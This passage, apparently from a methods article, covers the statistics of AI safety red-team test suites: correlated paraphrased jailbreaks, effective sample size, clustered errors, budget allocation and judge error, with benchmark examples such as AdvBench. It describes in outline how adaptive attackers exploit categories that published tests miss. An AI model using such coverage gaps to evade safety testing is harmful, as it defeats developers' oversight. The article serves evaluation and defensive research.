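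Neither figure is useful, because the designer chose the 50 wordings rather than drawing them at random. The method needs attacks collected independently of the list, such as incident reports or competition entries. Even then, it counts a category as seen after a single example, and one probe hardly tests a category. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) comes closer to what a tester needs by extending the method to estimate how often a system will meet conditions that have been observed fewer than a chosen number of times.

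Published research doesn't suggest that researchers are running out of new attacks. In the collection that Iyer and colleagues examined, the share of attack mentions that papers presented as new rose from 14.7% in late 2024 to 20.4% in early 2026. However, researchers have reasons to call their attacks new. The team also made its 24 cells broad enough to hold everything it kept, so by that classification nothing in the collection was new.

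### From software bugs to hostile users

Software testers adopted the same method to estimate how much risk remains after a test finds nothing, a question AI testers also face. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares ecology with fuzzing, which means automatically generating inputs to make software fail. It treats each input as an animal that an ecologist has caught, and each kind of program behaviour, such as a path through the code, as a species.

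If the fuzzer has found no bug, every input that would trigger one must belong to a species it hasn't discovered. The chance of discovering a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the next input triggers a bug, and f₁/n estimates that limit. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a survey of the field's open problems, includes the same argument.

Böhme cautioned that the estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and bugs that the tester's tools can recognise. For a safety test suite, that means attacks the designer's source could produce and harm the judge can detect. The chance of drawing each species must also stay roughly constant during the test. Many fuzzers break that condition because they keep inputs that led to new discoveries and generate variations on them. Böhme ran one such fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the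 estimates still had fairly low bias. The fuzzer made fewer discoveries over time, so its behaviour became more stable.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) fixes another weakness. A tester who recalculates the estimate after every observation and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop on a lucky run. The paper's method produces an upper limit that remains valid however often the tester checks it. In a trial on records of real coding sessions, with 538 categories of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. The sessions came from ordinary users, and most contained no failure.

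The tests may differ from real use as long as the difference is known. If a tester deliberately sends twice as many banking tasks as customers will, the method can give each banking task half the weight. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the failure rate could change arbitrarily from one observation to the next, because past results would then carry no information about future ones.

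An adaptive attacker creates much the same situation. Someone who has read the published tests can work only on the categories they miss, so the share of attacks from unseen categories could rise from 4% to 100%. Even someone who hasn't read the tests will drift towards those categories if the developer has trained the model to refuse the listed ones and the attacker changes approach after each refusal. Unlike a fuzzer, an adaptive attacker has no reason to settle into a stable pattern, and nobody knows the weights that would correct for the change.

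The estimate can still help a designer decide where to look next. If new entries from one group of testers almost never add a category, that group has probably run out of ideas, and the money would be better spent on different testers. But the estimate can't put an upper limit on the risk from people who are trying to get around the list.

### Coverage measured inside the model

Another approach ignores the designer's categories and looks at the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes from each prompt. Prompts about similar things tend to produce similar patterns of activations. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these patterns to score a test suite.

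They start with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts and find the 64 directions in which the activations vary most. They treat each direction as a safety concept, and some are easy to interpret: one responds to deception, another to weapons. The score averages six measures, including the share of concepts that at least one prompt in the suite activates strongly and the share of concept pairs that at least one prompt activates together. The measure based on pairs resembles pairwise coverage, except that the pairs are inside the model and the designer doesn't choose them.

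To test the score, Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompts to a basic suite. These are the average changes on three models, next to those for older measures that count the activity of individual neurons:

| Prompts added | Change in RACC score | Change in neuron-based score |
|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% |
| Rewordings of prompts in the suite | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |
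| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% |

Rewordings added less than a third as much as new prompts did. In another experiment, spreading 100 prompts over ten harm categories instead of two raised the score by 52%.

Wei and colleagues designed the score to ignore synonyms, so the results support categories over paraphrases less strongly than they seem to. They show that the design works on these models, but not that rewordings expose fewer failures. A separate experiment comes closer to testing that. The researchers took a pool of attacks, 70% of which had failed, and picked batches by how much each would raise the score. Halfway through, they had collected between 110 and 115 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 using the neuron-based measures.

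The score also depends on a list, because the calibration prompts determine which concepts count. When Wei and colleagues calibrated on two harm topics and tested with prompts on two others, the score was 25% lower than when the topics matched. A designer who added prompts on an entirely new topic might therefore see the score rise only a little, or even fall if the new prompts replaced old ones.

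A high score also doesn't mean that a prompt is dangerous. On one model, the prompt that activated the most pairs of concepts was a harmless-sounding question about protecting user data from hackers. On Qwen, one of the three models, the basic suite already activated almost every pair, so a better suite could hardly score higher on that measure.

RACC could help a developer remove near-duplicates before paying people to review them. Outside testers of a closed model can't use it because they can't access the model's activations. Wei and colleagues tried it only on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and whether it works on much larger ones is unknown.

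## Measuring how much paraphrases repeat one another

A tester who can't see inside a model can still measure repetition by checking whether paraphrases of the same attack succeed and fail together. The standard measure is the intra-group correlation, ρ (rho), which is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between groups of related probes rather than within them. In the illustrative suite, each group is one attack in its 50 wordings. If ρ is 1, all the wordings of an attack get the same result, so 49 of the 50 add nothing. The 50 wordings give as much information as 50 unrelated prompts if ρ is 0, because the result for one wording doesn't help predict the others.

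If the attack success rate is p and one wording of an attack has worked, the chance that another wording of the same attack also works is p + ρ(1 − p). With a success rate of 5% and a ρ of 0.3, this chance is 33.5%. The hypothetical Models A and B both failed on 1% of attempts, but ρ is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B.

To measure the repetition in a suite, the tester screens the prompts for near-duplicates and then runs a pilot with several paraphrases of each attack. The pilot gives an estimate of ρ, which two formulas convert into how many independent prompts the suite is equivalent to.

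### Screening for near-duplicates

The screen groups similar prompts before the tester pays for model responses. Software converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair. Identical prompts score 1, and unrelated prompts score close to 0. The tester chooses a threshold and treats any pair above it as near-duplicates.

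Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, audited AdvBench and HarmBench this way. They work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI, so they have some commercial interest in finding fault with public datasets. They used the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and tried similarity thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt in its dataset reached the threshold.

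There is no standard threshold, so Golchin and Wetter compared each dataset with a random sample from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They matched the sample sizes because a prompt in a larger set has more chances of finding a near-twin. At a threshold of 0.85, the results were:

| Dataset | Duplicated prompts | Duplicated problems in a GSM8K sample of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520 prompts) | about 89% | about 6% |
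| HarmBench (200 prompts) | 16% | 3.5% |

Even at a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench prompts had a near-duplicate. At 0.99, where matching prompts are almost exact copies, more than 11% still had one.

In their experiments, Golchin and Wetter set the threshold at 0.9 and kept one random prompt from each group of duplicates. This reduced AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207. They report keeping all 200 HarmBench prompts, which is odd because they also report that only 85% of them were unique at the same threshold. If the other 30 had near-duplicates, merging should have removed at least 15. This discrepancy doesn't affect the AdvBench result, which fits an earlier criticism in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) that AdvBench prompts have a highly repetitive structure.

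The repetition gets worse when researchers test only part of a dataset. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used as few as 40 or 50 prompts, often with no explanation of how the researchers picked them. Golchin and Wetter point out that many prompts in such a sample could come from a single group of near-duplicates.

GSM8K is a less lenient baseline than Golchin and Wetter suggest. They call it lenient because nobody expects maths problems to be as varied as real attacks, but short requests that open with the same few words can score as similar even when they ask for different things. They chose their embedding model partly to limit this effect, though it may still inflate the AdvBench figures. Meanwhile, two maths problems, one about apples and one about trains, can require the same sum and still count as unique. The gap between 89% and 6% is therefore strong evidence that AdvBench's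 wording is repetitive, but weaker evidence about how many distinct attacks it contains.

### Why outcomes matter more than wording

Prompts can look different and still test the same thing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a maths test that contains each question in ten languages. The translations share few words, but a model that got a question right in one language was more likely to get it right in the others. Similarly, a single fix might block two role-play attacks that have no sentence in common.

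Prompts with nearly identical wording can also require different responses. A request about a cleaning product and a request about a nerve agent can differ by one noun, and a model should answer the first and refuse the second. Rewording can change the result even when the request stays the same. In Golchin and Wetter's main experiment, models gave far more harmful answers when the prompts no longer contained overtly criminal language.

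Some evidence suggests that models respond more to meaning than to exact words. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a test of Llama-2-7B, an old and small model, under various personas. Ten paraphrases of each persona's description produced similar values on an internal measure related to refusal, while different personas produced clearly different values. But this experiment reworded personas rather than attacks, and similar internal values don't guarantee similar answers.

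AdvBench has 207 groups, but it can provide more or less information than 207 independent prompts. It provides more if rewordings often change the result, and less if prompts in different groups succeed and fail together. The screen is still useful for finding accidental copies and checking the designer's grouping, but someone should read the pairs near the threshold before merging them.

### Estimating ρ from a pilot

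The pilot should use the same model, judge and temperature as the main test. The tester should draw the pilot's attacks at random from the suite, because a pilot made only of attacks known to work can give a misleading ρ.

Suppose the tester sends five wordings of each of the 20 attacks, or 100 probes, and 14 of them draw a harmful response. These are the illustrative results:

| Harmful responses out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
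|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 13 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One common way to estimate ρ is analysis of variance, which compares two quantities. The first, B, measures how much the attacks differ from one another. The tester takes the difference between each attack's success rate and the overall 14%, squares it, adds up the squares, multiplies by the five wordings and divides by 19, which is the number of attacks minus one. This gives 0.276. The second, W, measures how much the wordings of the same attack differ. The tester squares the difference between each outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for not) and its attack's success rate, adds up the squares and divides by 80, which is the number of probes minus the number of attacks. This gives 0.085. With m wordings per attack, the estimate is:

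ρ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W) = (0.276 − 0.085) / (0.276 + 4 × 0.085) ≈ 0.31

A pilot of this size gives only a rough estimate. Without the attack that worked four times out of five, the estimate would have been 0.18. An estimate can be slightly negative when the successes happen to fall very evenly across the attacks, and the tester should then treat it as zero.

### From ρ to an effective sample size

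Correlated probes make a score less precise, and the size of the loss follows from how variances add up. Suppose every outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes in the same group have correlation ρ. The sum of m outcomes in a group then has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's average:

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

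If the suite has G independent groups of m probes each, the variance of the overall score is this amount divided by G. With n = Gm probes in total, the variance is (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The score on n unrelated probes would have a variance of σ²/n, so the bracketed term, called the design effect, is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent probes that would give the same precision.

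For the illustrative suite, with a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 1,000 prompts are worth 1,000/15.7, or about 64 independent ones. If the same number of prompts came from 200 attacks in five wordings each, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the suite would be worth about 455. Other values of ρ give:

| ρ | 20 groups of 50 | 200 groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
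| 0.02 | 505 | 926 |
| 0.1 | 169 | 714 |
| 0.3 | 64 | 455 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 333 |
| 1 | 20 | 200 |

Even a small correlation matters when groups are large. A ρ of 0.02 halves the number of independent prompts the first suite is worth. Adding paraphrases can never make G groups worth more than G/ρ independent prompts, which is about 67 for 20 groups and a ρ of 0.3. The suite is already worth 64, so more paraphrases would hardly improve the precision of its overall score.

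The tester can also express the loss as a wider margin of error. For a success rate of 5%, 1,000 independent probes have a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.7 percentage points. The design effect multiplies the variance by 15.7, so the standard error grows by a factor of about four (the square root of 15.7), to 2.7 points.

The formula assumes groups of equal size. When sizes differ, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, suggests using the average, which is reasonable if no group is far larger than the rest. But suppose 1,000 prompts consist of one group of 500 and 50 groups of ten. The average group has about 20 prompts, so at a ρ of 0.3 the suite would be equivalent to about 152 independent prompts. The exact calculation replaces m with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by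 n, which is 255 here, and gives only 13. The MLCommons proof of concept had a similar imbalance, with thousands of prompts on hate.

These figures all treat the suite's 20 attacks as a sample from a wider population of attacks. If the tester only wants the success rate of those 20, differences between them are no longer a source of error, and the 1,000 probes measure the rate precisely. Most readers want to know about other attacks too. For that purpose, the standard error covers only chance variation in which attacks are sampled. Designers don't choose attacks at random, and the standard error doesn't account for techniques that nobody thought of.

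The effective sample size is not a real count of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls it a first-order heuristic and advises against using it in formulas made for whole numbers of independent trials. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own success rate and uses a flexible curve to describe how those rates vary.

### Clustered standard errors

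Miller, who works at Anthropic, gives a standard error that the tester can calculate directly from the results, without estimating ρ and without needing groups of equal size. Let s be the outcome of a probe (1 for harmful, 0 for not) and s̄ the average over all n probes:

clustered SE = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different probes i and j in the same group. A pair adds a positive amount if both probes draw harmful responses or both draw refusals, and a negative amount if one draws a harmful response and the other a refusal. The resulting standard error is therefore larger when probes in the same group tend to get the same result.

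If all 50 harmful responses in the illustrative suite come from one category, the differences from the overall average of 0.05 add up to 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 in that category and to −2.5 in each of the other 19. For a large suite, Miller's formula gives almost the same result as squaring these totals, adding the squares, taking the square root and dividing by n. The squares add up to 2,375, which gives a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, seven times the ordinary one. The result should therefore be reported as 5% with a standard error of about 5 points.

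Miller applied the formula to three capability tests, using results from Anthropic models. Two consist of questions about passages of text, and the third is the maths test in ten languages. The last column here is not Miller's, but follows from his figures and the design effect formula:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
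| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.1 |
| MGSM (translated maths) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

Accounting for groups of related prompts doesn't always change the conclusion. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts built from 1,452 underlying harms. The paper repeated its main comparison after averaging the results within 1,410 groups. The gap fell only from 0.82 to 0.80, still far from zero. This check was reliable because there were more than a thousand groups.

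The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few attacks, because the tester has only a handful from which to estimate how much attacks vary. Twenty attacks provide 20 observations of that variation, whether each has five wordings or 500. If each attack produced two or three of the 50 harmful responses, the formula would give 0.2 points. This is lower than the ordinary standard error of 0.7 only because the results happened to be more even than chance would normally make them.

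Anglin simulated software that classified texts correctly 90% of the time, with about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people and a ρ of about 0.1. Intervals that ignored the grouping should have contained the true rate 95% of the time, but did so only about 65% of the time. The cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups to see how much the score varies, did better. But with fewer than 20 people, its intervals still contained the true rate less than 90% of the time.

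The best simple remedy in these simulations combined the effective sample size with a correction for the number of groups. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. With 20 groups, Anglin's correction replaces 1.96 with 2.09, the value from the t-distribution with 19 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of groups). With five groups, it uses 2.78. For 20 people, the correction raised the coverage of one type of interval from 93.0% to 94.7%. The correction would reduce the illustrative suite's effective size from 64 to about 56.

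These corrections help little when one attack accounts for every failure. In the example with a standard error of 4.9 points, the interval would run from −5% to 15%, but a success rate can't be negative. Counting attacks is better. One of the 20 worked, and an exact 95% interval for one success in 20 independent trials runs from 0.1% to 25%.

### Why ρ has to come from the system under test

A tester needs to estimate ρ separately for each model, because two models can have the same success rate on the same prompts and very different correlations, as Models A and B do. Even models trained in similar ways can have different weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing only the random seed (the starting point for the random choices made in training) moved models' refusal rates on harmful prompts by about two percentage points,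 and that the models broke on different attacks. The tester should also repeat the pilot after a major update, because a developer who fixes one attack completely may remove most of the variation between groups.

The correlation can also differ between categories. Wording might matter a great deal for hate and hardly at all for weapons, and a single pooled ρ would hide the difference. Estimating ρ within a category requires several attacks in that category, since one attack can't show how much attacks vary. The illustrative suite has only one attack per category, so it can supply only the pooled figure. Where categories contain several attacks, the tester should group by category rather than by attack when calculating the standard error of the overall score, because attacks that share a topic or technique may succeed or fail together.

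The choice of judge affects ρ because ρ measures how much scores agree, even when they are wrong. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the judge's instructions, and the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across six models, changes in wording alone accounted for most of the variation.

Random mistakes by the judge lower ρ. Imagine a model that refuses everything and a judge that wrongly marks a random 5% of the refusals as successful attacks. The tester would measure a success rate of 5% and a ρ near zero, and would conclude that the 1,000 prompts gave as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The 5% would be a precise estimate, but of the judge's error rate. Mistakes that affect a whole group raise ρ. For example, FAR.AI's judge missed a larger share of the successful attacks in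 biology than overall.

### What to assume without a usable estimate

A short search found no published values of ρ for paraphrased attacks, though some may exist. Kaur has proposed a reporting template in which testers state ρ or an upper bound for it. She reviewed nine public documents from AI developers, and none reported how their results were correlated. One of her examples is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. It didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate ρ even for repeated responses to the same prompt.

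In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 prompts about biological research to 19 models, five times each. Data like theirs would allow this calculation, but repeated responses to one prompt differ only by chance, so the correlation between them wouldn't show how much rewording an attack changes the result.

Indirect evidence suggests that ρ can be substantial. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, repeatedly attacked two models with 159 harmful requests, using three automated methods that varied the prompt. They fitted a beta distribution, the same curve that Kaur recommends, to the success rates across requests. Its two parameters, α and β, give ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). Feng and colleagues say that α is often below 1 and β below 2, which would put ρ above 0.25. However, some of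 their methods changed far more than the wording, and they warn that the fitted values apply only to a particular set of requests, attacker, model and judge.

A good model may produce too few harmful responses for the tester to estimate ρ. If none of the 100 pilot probes draws a harmful response, the results have no variance, and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. If only one does, the estimate is exactly zero. This makes the paraphrases look independent, but with only one success, the tester could not have seen two of them succeed together.

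Testers can run the same pilot on a weaker model, or on an earlier version of the same one, and use its ρ. This is better than guessing, but a stronger model may fail in a different pattern. Perhaps only a few attacks still work on it, and those work every time. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count each attack once, which gives the illustrative suite an effective size of 20 prompts. The exact value matters less than it might seem for a suite with so many paraphrases, because any ρ from 0.3 to 1 gives an effective size between 20 and 64, far below 1,000.

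## Dividing a fixed budget between categories, attacks and paraphrases

The effective sample size measures how precise a suite's results are, but not whether the same money could have bought a better suite. More paraphrases of an existing attack add little precision, but they are also cheap, so the best division depends on how much less a paraphrase costs than a new attack.

### The best number of wordings per attack

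Suppose each group in the suite is a new category with one attack in m wordings. Let c₁ be the cost of finding the category and devising its attack. Let c₂ be the cost of each wording, including the model's response and the judge's score. A budget of B pays for B/(c₁ + mc₂) groups, so the variance of the overall score is:

variance = (σ²/B) × (c₁ + mc₂) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

Multiplied out, this has only two terms that depend on m. The first, c₁(1 − ρ)/m, falls as m grows because more wordings even out the luck of any one of them. The second, c₂ρm, rises because money spent on wordings can't pay for new groups. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

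m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

As an illustration, let one paraphrase cost 1 unit and a new category with its attack cost 200. With a ρ of 0.3, the best m is √(200 × 0.7/0.3), or about 22. A budget of 10,000 units could buy any of these suites:

| Suite | Probes | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 groups of 1 | 49 | 1 | 49 |
| 48 groups of 5 | 240 | 2.2 | 109 |
| 45 groups of 22 | 990 | 7.3 | 136 |
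| 40 groups of 50 | 2,000 | 15.7 | 127 |
| 25 groups of 200 | 5,000 | 60.7 | 82 |

The largest suite has five times as many prompts as the best one and is worth 40% less. But using 50 wordings per attack, as the example suite does, is only slightly worse than using 22. At these prices, the example suite's main weakness is that it has only 20 attacks.

The answer changes a great deal with the price of a new attack:

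| c₁/c₂ | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42 | 22 | 14 | 7 |
| 20 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio falls if a person has to check that each paraphrase still makes the same request, because c₂ rises. It also falls if inventing an attack with software takes little more of the budget than rewording one. In that case, one or two wordings of each attack are enough.

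Household surveys pose the same problem, with villages in place of attacks and households in place of wordings. In *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, Pettersson and Sisouphanthong apply the formula, which they credit to the statistician Leslie Kish, to a survey in Laos that interviewed 15 households in each of 540 villages. With a ρ of 0.05, the best number of households per village was about 10, and interviewing 15 was still at least 94% as efficient. With a ρ of 0.25, the best number was four, and interviewing 15 was only between 61% and 70% as efficient. They call such calculations rather crude because the costs are approximate and a survey has many questions, each with its own ρ. A test suite has the same difficulty when ρ differs between categories.

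A designer doesn't need to know ρ precisely. Someone who plans for 0.3 and chooses 45 groups of 22 gets an effective size of 56 if the true value is 0.8, compared with 58 from the best plan for 0.8.

An estimated ρ of zero is more dangerous. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) derives the same formula and adds that when ρ is zero or less, everybody in the chosen clusters should be interviewed. For a test suite, that would mean using nearly the whole budget on paraphrases of very few attacks, even if the estimate is zero only because the pilot produced a single harmful response. A designer should instead assume a high ρ and include more attacks.

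The first few paraphrases of an attack add most of the precision that paraphrasing can provide. A'Hern (2021) makes the same calculation in *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* for medical studies that can take several samples from each patient. With a correlation of 0.35, taking a second sample from every patient improves precision as much as adding 48% more patients, but with a correlation of 0.85 it adds little. For attacks with a ρ of 0.3, adding a second wording of each is equivalent to adding 54% more attacks. Going from 50 wordings of each to 200 is equivalent to adding about 3% more.

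### Splitting the budget three ways

So far every category has had one attack. To decide between adding a new category and adding a second attack to an old one, the designer has to split the variance again. Suppose, for illustration, that categories account for 0.1 of the variance, attacks within a category for 0.2, and wordings of the same attack, including chance differences between responses, for 0.7. Two wordings of one attack then have a correlation of 0.3, as before, and two different attacks in one category have a correlation of 0.1.

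With K categories, A attacks in each and P wordings of each attack:

effective sample size = 1 / [0.1/K + 0.2/(KA) + 0.7/(KAP)]

More wordings reduce only the last term, and more attacks per category reduce the last two. Only new categories reduce all three. Each of these suites has 1,000 prompts:

| Categories | Attacks per category | Wordings per attack | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
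| 20 | 1 | 50 | 64 |
| 20 | 2 | 25 | 93 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 149 |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 169 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 526 |

Adding a second attack to each category raises the example suite's effective size from 64 to 93 independent prompts, with the total number of prompts unchanged. Further attacks add less, because with 20 categories the effective size can't exceed 200, however many attacks they contain. Spreading the same 1,000 attacks over 100 categories instead of 20 triples the effective size.

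The table leaves out the cost of inventing 1,000 attacks. Suppose the 200 units from the earlier example consist of 150 for finding a category and 50 for devising an attack, with a wording still at 1. The best numbers follow from the same reasoning at each level:

attacks per category = √[(150/50) × (0.2/0.1)] ≈ 2.4

wordings per attack = √[(50/1) × (0.7/0.2)] ≈ 13

With a budget of 10,000 units, the designer can have 36 categories, with two attacks per category and 13 wordings of each attack. This suite is equivalent to about 159 independent prompts, compared with 136 for a suite of 45 categories with one attack each.

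For a real model, a designer has to estimate these shares from a pilot with several attacks in each category and several wordings of each attack.

### When the listed categories are the whole target

These formulas, like the effective sample size itself, treat the categories as a sample from a wider population. But sometimes the listed categories are the only ones of interest, as when a company wants to know how a model does on the 12 hazards named in its policy. Survey statisticians call such groups fixed strata. Adding a thirteenth hazard would change what the company is measuring, not make the estimate more precise.

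If the list of categories is fixed, the first term in the formula, which accounts for differences between categories, disappears. In the illustrative case, a suite of 20 categories is then equivalent to 93 independent prompts if each category has one attack in 50 wordings, and to about 1,100 if each has 50 attacks in one wording. The second figure exceeds 1,000 because the suite represents every category equally, which a random draw of 1,000 prompts would not. Fixing the categories therefore removes the statistical reason to add new ones and greatly strengthens the reason to add new attacks within them.

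If the set of attacks is also fixed, only paraphrases can be added. A developer who has patched a system against 20 known attacks and wants to know whether the patches work should paraphrase those 20 attacks and ignore the formula.

Each fixed category also needs a minimum number of attacks, since readers will want a result for every category. The minimum depends on how low a failure rate the tester wants to rule out. With the same variance shares, 50 wordings of a single attack give only about as much information about its category as four independent prompts from that category.

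Beyond the minimum, equal numbers are rarely the best use of money. The standard rule in survey sampling, known as Neyman allocation, makes the number of tests in a category proportional to:

weight × standard deviation of the outcomes / √(cost per test)

Each category's weight should reflect how severe a failure would be and how often attackers are likely to try. The standard deviation for a failure rate of p is √[p(1 − p)], which rises with p up to 50%. Suppose a model fails on 20% of fraud attacks and 2% of weapons attacks, and the tests cost the same. With equal weights, fraud should get almost three times as many tests as weapons. If the designer counts a weapons failure as three times as bad as a fraud failure, the two categories should get about the same number.

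Under this rule, a category with no failures in the pilot would get no tests, however severe the harm, because its estimated standard deviation is zero. The minimum prevents this. For the same reason, the designer should set the severity weights before seeing any results.

### Searching for failures instead of measuring them

A developer who wants to repair a model cares more about finding at least one example of each weakness than about a precise average. Software testers argued for years about two ways to do this. Partition testing divides the possible inputs into classes and tests each class, much as a suite divides attacks into categories. Random testing draws from all possible inputs without dividing them.

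If a share θ of all inputs cause a failure, the chance that n random tests find at least one is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. For partition testing, the tester multiplies together the chances that each test finds nothing, using the failure rate of its own class, and subtracts the result from 1. The comparison depends on where the failures are. Suppose 5% of attacks work on a model and the tester can afford 20 probes, either at random or one in each of 20 categories:

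| Where the successful attacks are | Chance of finding one at random | Chance with one probe per category |
|---|---|---|
| All in one of 20 equally large categories | 64% | 100% |
| Spread evenly over 20 equally large categories | 64% | 64% |
| All in one category that contains 81% of possible attacks | 64% | 6% |

In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) worked out when such results occur. Partition testing does well when it groups the failures in a class where they are common. It can do far worse than random testing when the failures are in a class the tester rarely samples. But if all classes are the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is never worse than random testing.

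*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews proofs that extend this to classes of different sizes. Giving each class tests in proportion to its size is the only allocation that is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. In the last row of the table, this would put 81 of 100 probes in the large category and one in each of the others, with a 99% chance of finding a failure, the same as at random. When exact proportions aren't possible, Chen and colleagues recommend giving each class one test first, then giving each further test to the class with the lowest share of its inputs tested so far. They describe this as a conservative approach for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, since testers with that knowledge can do better.

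The main dispute was over how much better partition testing is in practice. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, simulated many combinations of class sizes and failure rates. In their variations on an earlier model, random testing was always at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. The advantage of partition testing grew when they made failures more common in classes that random tests seldom reached. They concluded that classes help when they concentrate tests where failures are likely, and that making each class more uniform matters much less.

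*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair, James and colleagues, 1998) later defended the usefulness of partition testing and disputed some of the earlier conclusions. Gutjahr (1999) showed that treating failure rates as known in advance had biased the comparison towards random testing. To see why uncertainty matters, suppose there are two categories, and each independently has a 50% chance that every attack works and a 50% chance that none does. One probe in each category finds a failure 75% of the time. Two random probes fall in the same category half the time, so they find a failure only 62.5% of the time.

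This is closer to the position of a safety tester, who seldom knows which categories a model is weak in. It supports testing every category at least once before testing any of them heavily. Hamlet and Taylor's result then suggests using the remaining probes on categories that had failures in the first round and on those that rarely come up in ordinary use, such as languages in which the model has had little safety training.

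The software results don't fully carry over. A category of attacks has no natural size, so the designer has to guess how often attackers will use it instead. More importantly, partition testing draws fresh inputs from across each class. Fifty wordings of one attack sample only that attack, not the rest of its category, so the example suite gets none of these guarantees.

### How much of the error comes from the judge

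All the calculations above assume that the judge adds no error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much it can add. In a pilot, several judges score the same items under several versions of their instructions, several times each. A statistical model then splits the variance of the average score between judges, items, instructions and repeated scorings, and between combinations of these, such as judges who disagree about particular items.

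For AILuminate, Messing used 36 demonstration prompts and the responses of four models. After three refusals were dropped, 141 items remained, which a panel of three other models judged. The comparison case was MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge because it has an answer key.

| Source of variance in the average score | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% | no judge |
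| Judges disagree about particular items | 16.7% | no judge |
| Judges react differently to reworded instructions | 12.4% | no judge |
| Items in the same category differ | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Models find different questions hard | not measured | 10.5% |
| Wording of the instructions | under 0.5% on its own | 2.7% in all its forms |

The three sources that involve judges make up 73% of the variance on AILuminate. That share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing removed any one judge, so no single judge was responsible for it.

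These are shares of the error in an average, so they depend on how many items and judges were averaged. Applying the paper's formula in reverse gives roughly 20 times as much variation between items as between judges. Judges still dominate the error because the study had only three of them, compared with 141 items. The imbalance is even larger in official suites, which have thousands of prompts.

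Messing never reworded an attack, so the last row of the table is not evidence that paraphrases are a waste of money. In the safety study, an item is a prompt together with the response it received, and only the judge's instructions varied. On MMLU, the instructions around each question varied, while the question stayed the same. Neither result shows how often a model that refuses one wording of an attack will comply with another.

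Wording may not always have a small effect, even for judges. In the study of 12 judge instructions described earlier, wording changed the measured harm rate a great deal. Messing required every version to keep the same scoring rules and answer format, which may explain part of the difference. On MMLU, a fifth version mistakenly omitted the request for a single letter, so many answers were cut off. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

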